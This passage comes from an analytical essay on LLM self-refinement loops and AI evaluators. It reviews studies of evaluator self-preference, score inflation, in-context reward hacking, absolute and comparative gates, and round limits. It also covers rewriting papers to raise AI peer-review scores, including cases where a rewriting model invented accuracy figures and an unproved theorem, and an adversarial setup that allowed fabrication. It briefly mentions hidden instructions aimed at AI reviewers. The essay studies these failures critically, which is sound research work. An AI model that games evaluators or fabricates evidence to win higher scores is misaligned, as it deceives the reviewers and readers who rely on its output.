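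The rule for keeping revisions could produce much of this rise by itself, because it favours versions that the evaluator overrated by chance. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues tested selection without rewriting by having Llama 2 7B produce several independent translations and keep the one it scored highest. It overrated a single translation by 8.75 points on average, but the one it chose from 32 by 20.9. It is unclear how much of the growth over ten rounds came from selection. Scoring the final translations again would have helped to show this.

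The models also lacked the correct translation that the student had. When a separate program with access to it gave them the location, type and severity of each error, their translations improved steadily by BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a correct translation. In the diabetic mice example, GPT-4 reached a human score of −1 in two revisions. It could fix the errors once the program had found them, which fits the earlier evidence that the evaluator is usually the weak part of the loop.

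Even without that help, the translations became more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic scorer. This resembles the lasting gains in grammar and punctuation in the essay experiment. A fluent mistranslation may be worse for the reader than an awkward one, because the error is harder to notice.

A score can also become inflated while quality is still improving. In a sentence-writing task that *Self-Refine* also used, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every given word rose from around 2% to 20% by the fifth round, but GPT-3.5's own estimate rose much faster. Stopping the loop at the first sign of inflation would have prevented some of the real improvement, although the gains leveled off after the fifth round.

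### Different meanings of reward hacking

The term "in-context reward hacking" covers two different findings. In a study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, also from 2024, a loop rewrote tweets to make them more engaging. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, the tweets also became more toxic, and the study used simulated humans instead of real ones. Reward hacking in that study means harm to a second goal that the loop wasn't optimizing for, so it could occur even if the evaluator was right that the tweets had become more engaging.

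Jane Pan and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" where there is a single goal. The model and the human raters score with the same rubric, and the hacking is the divergence between their scores. Xu and colleagues measure "self-bias", the average amount by which a model's score for its own work exceeds the true score. This bias can exist before any rewriting.

Suppose the water company asks for a notice that more residents will read, and the loop produces one with the headline "Is your water safe?" If more people read it and some of them panic, Alexander Pan's definition applies, and the company needs a criterion that penalizes causing alarm. If the evaluator predicts more readers but residents throw the notice away, Jane Pan's definition applies, and the company needs a better evaluator.

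The definitions also differ in what people have to measure. Jane Pan's requires human ratings on the loop's own rubric, while Alexander Pan's requires somebody to think of a possible side effect before looking for it.

### Whether evaluators favour their own model's text

A model might overrate its own rewrites because they are in its own style. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations from another system without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the original translations too low. After paraphrasing, all three models' scores rose relative to BLEURT's. The models rated the paraphrases as better translations, although they were somewhat worse.

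Newer models also seem to prefer their own text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model.

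First place is rank 1, so a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. The result was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 places. The models also scored the answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria.

| Model | Places higher than the others ranked it | Points above the others' scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
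| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Careless ranking could explain part of the result for the weakest models. Qwen's answers usually came near the bottom, so a judge that ranked partly at random would move them up. The same randomness would move Claude Opus 5's answers down, because the other judges usually placed them near the top, yet Opus ranked its own answers almost a full place higher than the other judges did.

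Removing the rubric barely changed the average, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the authors' names reduced it slightly. The preference therefore seems to depend on the text rather than the names. Ansari and colleagues suggest style, formatting and habits of reasoning as possible causes. Agreement about the medical facts could also contribute.

A publish gate usually relies on scores, which show a different pattern from rankings. Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing ones but scored them 0.75 points lower than the other models did, presumably because it scores strictly in general. With the same threshold, Terra would probably hold back more of its own drafts than Gemini 3.7 Flash would. A developer who switches evaluators to avoid self-preference may also have to reset the threshold.

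Longer answers also did better. When the same judge scored answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher. Some long answers surely deserved their higher scores because they were more complete, but a judge that preferred length would also reward padding.

The experiment involved no rewriting. Physicians also had not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model's ranking of its own answer was further from expert opinion than the other models' rankings were.

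Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the self-preference found in earlier research came from the evaluator's uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong may also struggle to recognise a right answer, and may pick its own by guessing. To test this, they repeated four earlier studies and replaced the evaluator's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one by another model. If the evaluator picks the substitute just as often, it can't have been picking its own answer because it wrote it.

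On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being better, but subtracting the chance it gave the substitutes left only 4.9 percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers a lower chance, 22.3%, but 11.9 points remained after the subtraction.

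This complicates a finding by Xu and colleagues, who saw less self-bias in the largest version of Llama 2 and concluded that size helps reduce it. A larger model may overrate its bad work less often because it judges better, while a larger share of its remaining errors comes from favouring its own text. However, most of the models in this test are old, and no one has yet tried the substitution on the clinical answers.

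Using another model as the evaluator should reduce errors caused by self-preference. But if the question is too hard to judge, another model of similar ability will probably also misjudge it, and a reference document or a test would help more.

### Rewriting with no score to chase

Repeated rewriting also changes a text when no evaluator is involved. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. Each time, it received the same instruction to improve the writing without changing the content, with no critique or score.

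Most of the editing happened at once. With random variation in the model's word choice switched off, the first rewrite changed about 6% of an average abstract, measured in characters, and the tenth changed 0.03%. All 50 abstracts reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rewrites on average. With the normal amount of random variation, the average change Δ at step *t* followed

Δ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070.

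The first term shrinks by about 60% with each rewrite. The second is a floor of 0.7%, which represents small changes to punctuation and phrasing that continue after the rest of the abstract has stopped changing.

Wu and colleagues interpret the end point as a style that the model prefers. Some of the stability may also come from the prompt, which instructed GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. In the essay experiment, by contrast, the generator had to edit in every round.

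This process had no score to raise, so settling on a preferred style isn't gaming by itself. The style might also be an improvement. For ten of the abstracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first rewrite and the tenth rewrite, and it chose the tenth rewrite every time. It also judged that the technical meaning was preserved in every case.

No human rated the abstracts, and Gemini's scores look too high. The conciseness score rose by 0.3 points with the first rewrite and by another 0.8 between the first and the tenth, although the later rewrites changed very little. Gemini's scores may exaggerate small differences because it saw the versions together.

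The result would matter for gaming if an evaluator gave higher scores to the preferred style. Each rewrite would then move the text towards that style and raise its score, even if readers saw no benefit. Xu and colleagues' paraphrasing test makes this plausible for a loop in which one model both rewrites and evaluates, but Wu and colleagues couldn't observe it because they had no such evaluator.

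### Recent comparisons with human raters

Searches in October 2026 found no replication of the essay experiment that used human raters and models from 2025 or 2026. One may exist, but in September 2026 Wahi still relied on the two Pan papers as evidence for in-context reward hacking and reported no new experiments with language models. It is therefore unclear whether current models inflate their scores as GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4's milder result suggests they may do so less, but the clinical rankings suggest that some inflation may remain.

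Two recent studies cover parts of the comparison. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), subject experts chose the best of several versions of an answer and judged how much more work it needed. When they chose a version revised in response to a critique, 52% said it needed no further improvement, compared with 42% when they chose the original. Chance could easily explain this difference. There are no evaluator scores to compare with the experts' judgments.

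*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a model's scores with a person's. Decompiled code is a program reconstructed by software from its compiled form, usually with meaningless names and no comments. One model and one human rater, who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses, scored 20 pairs of raw and refined code. Both preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs. The human's average score for overall usefulness was 3.00 for the raw code and 4.25 for the refined code, but the gap between the model's scores was 2.8 times as large.

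Nearly all of that disagreement concerned the raw code, which the model scored much lower than the human did. In the essay experiment, the model and the raters agreed about the originals but disagreed about the rewrites. An evaluator that is too harsh on first drafts makes rewriting look more valuable than it is, even if its final scores are accurate. The study had only one human rater and 20 pairs, so it can't establish whether the model or the human was wrong about the raw code.

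## Experiments on the number of rounds and on the gate

The designer of a loop has to decide how many rounds to allow and whether the gate may reject a rewrite and keep the older draft. Experiments on counselling replies, question answering, code and board-game rulebooks give some idea of how much these choices matter, but in two of these experiments the evaluator that guided the loop also scored the result.

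### How much each further round adds

In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that checks a chatbot's counselling replies before the user sees them. The evaluator uses a rubric for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. It rates qualities such as empathy and counts behaviours such as questions and affirmations. Testing the loop on people in distress would be risky, so another model played the person seeking help. Each simulated conversation started from the first third of a real counselling session.

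To test whether extra rounds help, the researchers set a threshold two standard deviations below the average score of good human sessions. They sent conversations that scored below it back for revision, up to four times. The last column below is calculated from their pass rates.

| Revisions | Conversations that met the threshold | Share of the earlier failures that passed in this round |
|---|---|---|
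| 0 | 69.0% | |
| 1 | 77.3% | 27% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 17% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 9% |

Kim and colleagues' pass rates suggest that it takes two revisions to capture most of the attainable improvement, not one as they conclude. The first revision produced 8.2 of the 18.8 points gained, and the second produced another 6.7. After that, the gains shrank faster than the number of failing conversations, presumably because the remaining ones were harder to fix. The fourth round fixed about three conversations out of roughly 260.

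The pass rate could not have fallen, because only failing conversations stayed in the loop. The same evaluator wrote the feedback and decided what passed, so some of the later passes may be due to chance. Average rubric scores rose significantly only with the first revision, but so few conversations were left in the later rounds that the test could have missed a modest gain. The researchers read the replies and found that the first revision usually corrected clear faults, such as too many questions or overly directive advice, while later revisions mostly made the wording more generic. The generator seems to have been GPT-5-nano, a small model, since the results match those for that model elsewhere in the paper.

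Reference answers provide a more independent measure. In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) had GPT-4.1 review and revise its own answers for five rounds, with no gate. The prompts described possible faults, such as failing to quote the source, and left the model to find and fix them. The model did three tasks of 100 items each. In the first, it decided whether a scientific abstract supported a claim and quoted the evidence. In the second, it selected the sentences in a privacy policy that answered a user's question. In the third, it explained whether one statement followed from another, and a separate model checked how much of a human explanation its answer covered.

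| | First draft, faults not described | First draft, faults described | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the evidence found in abstracts | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Share of relevant policy sentences found (recall) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Share of selected policy sentences that were relevant (precision) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
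| Share of human reasoning steps covered | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Nearly all the gains from revision came in the first three rounds. On the scientific abstracts, a first prompt that described the faults raised the score by 11 points, and three rounds of revision added another 12. On the explanations, that first prompt produced the whole gain. As in the checklist experiments, a single call that states the criteria can provide some of the benefit that seems to come from the loop.

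### When later rounds do harm

On the privacy policies, GPT-4.1 found more of the relevant sentences after revising but also picked up more irrelevant ones. The harmonic mean of precision and recall rose modestly, from 0.54 to 0.59. Half of the questions had no answer in the policy, and GPT-4.1 wrongly reported one for 21 of those 50 before revising and for 33 afterwards.

One of the two faults described in the prompt was leaving out relevant information. When Dewri removed that description, the model became more precise and better at recognising unanswerable questions, but it found fewer of the relevant sentences. With the description included, the loop did what its criteria rewarded, but it served users less well when they needed to know that the policy didn't answer their question. Dewri also warns of "hallucinated compliance", in which a model writes a plausible but wrong explanation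 that only seems to fix the described faults.

Revision in the counselling loop also made some things better and others worse. The loop's rubric favours reflecting back what a person has said over asking questions, and one of its standard critiques is an instruction to replace at least one question with a statement. After a single revision, the average number of questions per reply fell from 0.76 to 0.25. A clinician on the research team compared 48 replies with their revisions and judged 30 of the revisions clearly better, 8 about the same and 10 worse. In some cases the revision had replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which gave the client less chance to talk about their own reasons for change, the reasons motivational interviewing is meant to draw out.

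Kim and colleagues also recruited 60 mental health professionals, who rated replies one at a time and gave revised ones higher marks for empathy, safety and four other qualities, so a single revision probably helped on balance. The professionals rated only single revisions, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a third or fourth would have removed more of the conversation's depth.

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) followed much longer series of rewrites. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B each worked on 50 research ideas, 50 programming tasks and 50 difficult mathematics problems. For each one, the model wrote a first version and then revised it eleven times, without an evaluator. For each revision, the model was given only its previous version and a fixed instruction, such as to improve it or to make the code faster, without the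 original task.

Programs did best before any revision. When the instruction was to maximise speed, 90% of Claude's first versions passed their tests. Pass rates then dropped quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth version. With vaguer instructions, Claude's programs grew to over 40 times their original length. Some of the drop in pass rates probably comes from hiding the task from the model, which may then rename or remove something the tests require. In one series, a version failed because it no longer had a function that the tests called. A loop that kept the task in the prompt and stopped once the tests passed would have avoided much of the damage.

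In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose over the twelve versions, from 32% to 45% for Claude and from 7% to 41% for Llama. When the instruction was to explain each step in more detail, Llama ended at 82%.

That last figure is hard to believe. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and the problems were all rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty. Under the same instruction, only 1% of the phrases in its twelfth version were new, yet most new correct answers reportedly appeared between the eighth and twelfth versions. A Gemini model did the grading, and it received all twelve attempts together with the correct answer. Having people check a sample of its grades would help show whether Llama had solved the problems.

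Even in mathematics, later revisions could replace a right answer with a wrong one. One problem was to find the number from which onwards a certain network is connected, which is 14. Claude started with 15, corrected it to 14 in the third version, kept that answer through the sixth, and then returned to 15 for the rest of the series. A loop that releases its last draft would have given the wrong answer. Similarly, the Anthropic engineer sometimes preferred a middle version of an application to the last one.

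Research ideas changed most when the instruction was to make them more novel and surprising. One of Claude's ideas began as a swarm of small sensors for mapping ocean currents. The third version proposed quantum-entangled organisms that could sense the future, and the twelfth described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Gemini's originality rating rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its feasibility rating fell from 5 to 1. A gate that checked only originality would have accepted this change.

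### Whether it helps to refuse rewrites

A gate could prevent some of these losses by refusing any rewrite that is worse than the current draft. In *COBG*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a loop with such a gate for board-game rulebooks. They trained one model to write and revise rulebooks and another to evaluate them, using 180,000 player reviews. Both models started from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The evaluator can rate a rulebook from 1 to 10, describe its flaws or report none, and choose which of two versions has fewer flaws.

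A round has four steps:

1. The evaluator looks for flaws. If it finds none, the loop stops.
2. The generator writes five candidate rewrites based on the critique.
3. The evaluator compares every pair of candidates twice, swapping their order the second time. A candidate wins a pair only if the evaluator prefers it both times, and the one with the most wins goes forward.
4. The evaluator compares that candidate with the current rulebook in the same way. If the candidate wins, it becomes the current rulebook. Otherwise the old version stays and the loop stops.

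Swapping the order guards against a preference for whichever text comes first. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

Li and colleagues tested it on 207 games held out of the training data. For comparison, they ran an ungated loop in which the generator followed a general instruction to repair the rulebook, wrote five candidates and always kept the first. They also tried GPT-5.4 in place of the trained evaluator, then repeated every version with GPT-5.4 as the generator.

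| | Trained generator: rating | Trained generator: no flaw found | GPT-5.4 as generator: rating | GPT-5.4 as generator: no flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6.95 | 30.4% | 7.01 | 13.5% |
| Ungated revision | 6.99 | 32.4% | 7.03 | 15.5% |
| Gated by GPT-5.4 | 7.01 | 33.3% | 7.04 | 15.9% |
| Gated by the trained evaluator | 7.08 | 36.7% | 7.07 | 19.3% |

The trained evaluator's gate gave the largest gains with both generators. With the trained generator, the gain was 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and 13 more rulebooks had no reported flaw. The published rulebooks for the same games averaged 7.12, and the evaluator found no flaw in 33.3% of them. Its standard for "no flaw" is therefore demanding, and may differ slightly from the one that publishers and players use.

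The trained evaluator produced all the scores in the table and had also selected the rewrites in the last row. The scores in that row would probably have risen even if the selection had only exploited the evaluator's quirks. In the evaluator's own loop, the share of rulebooks without a reported flaw couldn't fall, because a rulebook left the loop as soon as the evaluator reported no flaws.

The ungated loop also lacked the critique and the selection among the five candidates, and either omission could account for the difference. A better control would keep both steps and accept the winning candidate every time.

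When GPT-5.4 was the evaluator, it told rulebooks with an added flaw from the originals with 92% accuracy, close to the trained evaluator's 97%. It was much worse at diagnosing flaws that players had reported. A Gemini model scored its diagnoses 3.8 out of 10, against 5.7 for the trained evaluator's. This suggests that the critique matters a lot, and that the trained evaluator's advantage may come more from better critiques than from better decisions about what to refuse.

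Li and colleagues also used human readers as a check that doesn't depend on the evaluator's scores. They randomly chose 50 of the 122 games in which the gate had accepted at least one rewrite. Three readers compared the first and final rulebooks without knowing which was which, and the majority preferred the final version for 37 games (74%). Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 60% to 84%. This is decent evidence that the whole procedure improves rulebooks, but not that the gate helps, because the readers never compared gated with ungated revisions.

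In another comparison, GPT-5.4 revised rulebooks for 50 new designs in two gated loops, one using the trained evaluator and the other using GPT-5.4 itself as the evaluator. Six readers judged each pair, and the majority preferred the version from the trained evaluator's loop in 29 cases and the other version in 11, with 10 ties. This supports using a better evaluator, but again the readers had no ungated version to compare.

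### What the gate accepted and refused

The evaluator found flaws in 144 of the 207 first drafts, and these went into the loop.

| Round | Rulebooks revised | Winning candidates refused | Winning candidates accepted | Accepted versions with no flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 22 | 122 | 6 |
| 2 | 116 | 21 | 95 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 18 | 73 | 3 |
| Total | 351 | 61 | 290 | 13 |

The gate refused 17% of the winning candidates overall. The rate rose from 15% in the first round to 20% in the third. Improvements may have become harder to find, but a change this small could also be due to chance. The readers didn't judge the refused candidates, so it is unclear how many were worse than the drafts they would have replaced.

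The gate accepted 290 rewrites as better than their predecessors, but only 13 rulebooks ended with the evaluator finding no flaw. The other 131 left the loop with at least one flaw that the evaluator had reported. When the same evaluator rated the 122 revised rulebooks, 91 scored higher than their first drafts and 31 scored lower. Noise may explain some of the declines, since each score is an average of 30 ratings that vary.

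A series of apparent improvements may not add up to an overall improvement. In the sample of 50 games, the evaluator and the readers chose the same version, first or final, in 41. The readers preferred the final version in only 37, so in at least four games both they and the evaluator must have preferred the first draft, even though the evaluator had approved every revision between the two.

### Absolute and comparative gates

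The counselling loop uses an *absolute* gate, which checks a draft's score against a fixed threshold. The board-game loop uses a *comparative* gate, which checks a rewrite against the draft it would replace.

The second draft of the water company's notice gave the street and the hours but didn't mention brown water. It was much better than the first draft, so a comparative gate would accept it. If the loop then reached its round limit and released the current draft, residents would get no warning about brown water. An absolute gate with a minimum score for completeness would hold that draft back.

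Suppose the next rewrite adds the warning but drops the hours. It would also fail the absolute gate, but the loop would continue from it, and later rewrites might never restore the hours. A comparative gate could reject this rewrite and keep the second draft.

| Problem | Absolute gate | Comparative gate |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft is poor | Holds them all back | Keeps the one that looks best |
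| A rewrite makes a failing draft worse | Lets the loop continue from the worse version | Refuses the rewrite |
| The evaluator overrates all drafts equally | Releases poor drafts | Still chooses the better draft |
| The evaluator rewards padding or invented facts | Releases drafts that contain them | Prefers drafts that contain them |

Both kinds of gate depend on the evaluator's judgement, so neither stops gaming. Choosing the best of several candidates may even make gaming more likely.

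An absolute gate also needs a meaningful threshold. Kim and colleagues based theirs on human counselling sessions, a source outside the loop. They also tested an evaluator with a general prompt that asked whether each reply was appropriate, empathetic and helpful. It sent back only 0.4% of replies, compared with 33% for the evaluator with the counselling rubric, and its conversations scored about the same as those with no evaluator.

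A comparative gate that checks each draft only against the previous one can miss gradual decline. Comparing the final draft with the first takes little extra compute and would have caught the four or more rulebooks for which the evaluator preferred the original.

A system can use a comparative gate to choose which draft to revise next and an absolute gate to decide whether to release it. The board-game loop partly does this. It stops when the evaluator finds no flaw, but it returns the current rulebook even if the evaluator finds flaws in every round.

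### What a round limit can and cannot do

A fixed round limit caps the number of model calls. In the board-game loop, each round takes one search for flaws, five rewrites and about 22 comparisons, so three rounds can require more than 80 calls for a single rulebook. The limit also caps the optimisation pressure, or how hard the loop pushes drafts towards a high score. Three rounds produce up to 15 drafts that the evaluator might overrate, and ten rounds would produce up to 50.

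The limit depends only on the number of rounds, so it doesn't distinguish a finished draft from one the generator can't improve. Of the 73 rulebooks that reached the limit, 70 still had a reported flaw and three no longer did. Another round might have helped some of those 70, but the number of rounds alone doesn't show which.

Other stopping rules have similar problems. The gate may have rejected a rewrite because the current rulebook was good or because all five candidates were poor. Letting the model decide when to stop is no safer, since the models in *REFINEBENCH* usually stopped early even though most of their answers still failed. A system should therefore record whether each loop ended with a pass, a rejection or the round limit, and treat only a pass as a sign that the draft is ready.

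When a model evaluates text without new outside information, these experiments support a limit of two or three rounds. The first two revisions produced most of the gain in counselling pass rates, and the first three produced nearly all of the gain in Dewri's tasks. The probability calculations also showed that later passes are more likely to be false. A low limit gives rewrites fewer chances to lose qualities that the rubric doesn't measure, such as the open questions that went missing from the counselling replies.

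The case for a low limit is weaker when each round produces new facts, such as a failed software test or a disproved step in a proof, and less clear when the loop has a strong evaluator. The trained evaluator's scores for the rulebooks were still rising in the third round, whereas those for the ungated loop and the loop gated by GPT-5.4 had levelled off after the first. A fourth round might have improved the rulebooks further or only raised their scores. A developer could check by having people compare drafts from successive rounds on a few dozen tasks, and set the limit at the round after which they no longer prefer the newer draft.

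## Rewriting research papers to raise the scores of AI reviewers

Peer review at machine-learning conferences is a good place to study whether rewriting can game an evaluator. Reviewers follow written guidelines and give numerical scores, and human scores are available for comparison. A paper must be accepted to be published, although the people who decide don't simply apply a score threshold. Authors also have a motive to game the process, since one paper at a leading conference can change a career.

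AI already writes some peer reviews. One of the largest conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), received 75,800 reviews for its 2026 meeting. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection program classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Most conferences forbid authors to hide instructions to AI reviewers in a paper, but generally allow them to polish the text with AI.

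### How well AI and human reviewers agree

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers and compared their scores with the human ones.

| Reviewers of the same paper | Correlation between their scores |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

The researchers call the agreement between AI and human reviewers weak, but two humans hardly agreed better with each other (their scores had a correlation of 0.14). If each human score is the paper's quality plus an independent error, even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.37 (the square root of 0.14) with a single human's scores.

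The agreement between the two models raises more concern about gaming. They may both notice merits that people miss, or they may share preferences that have little to do with merit. In the second case, an author who satisfies one model has a good chance of satisfying the other. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers. On ICLR's scale, 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold, so the average paper would be accepted by either model but not by the human reviewers.

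Human scores were also better than AI scores at predicting which papers the conference accepted. Baumann and colleagues checked this on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Part of this gap is probably because most papers had more human reviews to average. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores.

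Hatzel and colleagues compared AI and human scores on a five-point scale for papers on language technology. Their most accurate combination of model and prompt was off from the average human score by 0.65 points, barely better than the 0.68 from giving every paper the same score. The best correlation between AI and human scores was 0.281, slightly above the 0.264 between humans. However, they compared each AI score with the closest human score, which favours the AI on papers with several reviews.

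### One automatic rewrite

To test whether authors could game these reviewers, Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each of the 60 papers once to raise its score. The model was given the paper's full source text and an AI review. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. The researchers tried four versions of the instruction, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), making 24 combinations. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 raised scores more than GPT-5.1 with all three reviewers.

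The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which the researchers consider consistent with models rating their own text higher. But no Claude model rewrote any papers, so the GPT reviewers may raise their scores more no matter which model does the rewriting.

The experiment had no control in which the models reviewed the unedited papers a second time. Random scoring errors are unlikely to explain the average gain, because the researchers chose the papers regardless of their scores, so errors in both directions should largely cancel out. But they could explain many of the rises and falls in individual papers' scores.

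Baumann and colleagues call this procedure "paper laundering" because they believe it improves a paper's style without improving the science. They support this with word counts. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may", and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis, such as "robust", and removed 23. These counts can't show that the rest of the paper stayed the same, and the extra hedging might improve a paper that originally claimed too much.

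The researchers also read five of the rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of experimental results with invented accuracy figures, another a theorem that the original never proved, and a third a section of generic answers to reviewers' questions. A section on social impact, added to a paper about making undetectable deepfakes, seemed reasonable to them.

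The rewriting model couldn't run experiments. If a review asked for one, the model could leave the criticism unanswered or invent results. The invented results are comparable to the survey of 40 water companies, and they make a paper worse whatever its score. Because of them, style alone may not account for the 0.45-point gain.

### Papers that become more alike

Baumann and colleagues also found that rewriting made the papers more similar to one another. They measured this with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar wording and meaning into similar lists of numbers. The average similarity between two papers, based on their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers warn that if the practice spreads, scientific writing will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward.

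It is unclear exactly which texts they compared, because they report 6,903 pairs and 60 papers make only 1,770. The AI reviewer may also not have caused the convergence. A model that rewrites 60 papers will probably make them more alike even without scores, since GPT-5.5 settled on a stable style when it repeatedly rewrote abstracts without feedback. Comparing these rewrites with rewrites of the same papers made without a review would show how much of the convergence comes from rewriting to satisfy the reviewer.

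### Ten rounds and a baseline without edits

Hatzel and colleagues tested a longer loop on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology. About a third had been rejected. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, reviewed every paper and edited it in response.

They tried three editing instructions. The "constrained" instruction allowed only cosmetic edits. The "default" instruction followed Baumann and colleagues' but left out the parts that might lead to deeper changes. The "adversarial" instruction allowed the model to fabricate results. As a baseline, Qwen3.6-35B also reviewed the unedited papers ten more times.

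| | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Adversarial (fabrication allowed) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Constrained (cosmetic edits only) | 22% | 42% | 36% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, but they also rose for 27% when papers were reviewed again unchanged (first row). New reviews alone would therefore produce about three-quarters of the increases that Hatzel and colleagues' conclusion attributes to the edits. Compared with this baseline, cosmetic edits increased the share of scores that rose by about 9 percentage points and reduced the share that fell by about 6. The average gain was statistically significant but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation.

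The baseline varied so much because the reviewer was inconsistent. When Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the same paper three times with the same prompt, at least one score differed for 52% to 85% of papers, depending on the prompt. An author with access to such a reviewer could get a higher score without editing the paper, by requesting reviews until one was favourable.

Cosmetic edits worked better on rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell, than on accepted ones, where 33% rose and 24% fell. The edits seem to have made a difference beyond any natural recovery from unluckily low first scores. In the baseline, where the model reviewed the rejected papers again without edits, only 26% of scores rose and 29% fell.

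### Why permission to fabricate didn't help more

In the adversarial setting, about as many scores rose as with cosmetic edits, and more fell, although Hatzel and colleagues had expected fabricated results to raise scores substantially. Only the rejected papers showed a significant average gain.

The researchers suggest two explanations. An invented experiment may contradict something elsewhere in the paper, and the next review may penalize the inconsistency. Alternatively, the model's safety training may have stopped it from inventing much evidence.

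The higher share of falling scores fits the first explanation. For the second, the researchers point out that the model rarely chose the most blatant options, such as changing the numbers in a results table, and almost always added descriptions of methods and experiments instead. But that category explicitly included experiments that nobody had performed, so the choice doesn't show that the model avoided fabrication. The percentages in this row fit a sample of 660 papers rather than 984. If the other papers dropped out for reasons related to their content, the comparison with cosmetic edits is less reliable.

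### Why the two studies disagree

Baumann and colleagues found a significant gain from a single rewrite. Hatzel and colleagues found no significant effect after ten rounds with the default instruction, which they had modelled on Baumann's. They object that the original instruction did not restrict the rewriter to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged substantial ones. The invented results and the unproved theorem support this objection.

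However, Hatzel and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which instruction produced which result. The main text describes the default instruction as the one based on Baumann's, but in the appendix, the instruction worded most like Baumann's is labelled "constrained", the setting that did raise scores. If the appendix labels are correct, the two studies largely agree that this kind of instruction raises scores slightly, but if the main text is correct, they still disagree.

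Other design differences could explain it. Baumann's rewriter could change the whole paper at once, while the default and constrained instructions asked for one edit per round, or about ten in total. Baumann's reviewers scored in tenths of a point on a ten-point scale, while Hatzel's used a five-point scale with steps of half a point or more, which can hide small changes. Baumann and colleagues also used more capable models.

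In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, another team (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the single rewrite on a subset of their own papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team averaged several reviews of each paper, which reduces noise, so one rewrite probably does raise scores modestly.

### Larger gains with the evidence held fixed

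Yang and colleagues also built a longer loop that dealt with the objection about changed content by rewriting the text but leaving the data, tables, figures, equations and proofs alone. It compared versions to decide which revisions to keep. On more than 500 papers, up to eight rounds of revision raised the scores from three AI reviewers by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

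Some of this gain may come from selection, since the loop kept the version with the best reviews. Ordinary revision may explain another part. On a subset of papers, the researchers ran a loop that revised the whole text without trying to manipulate the reviewer.

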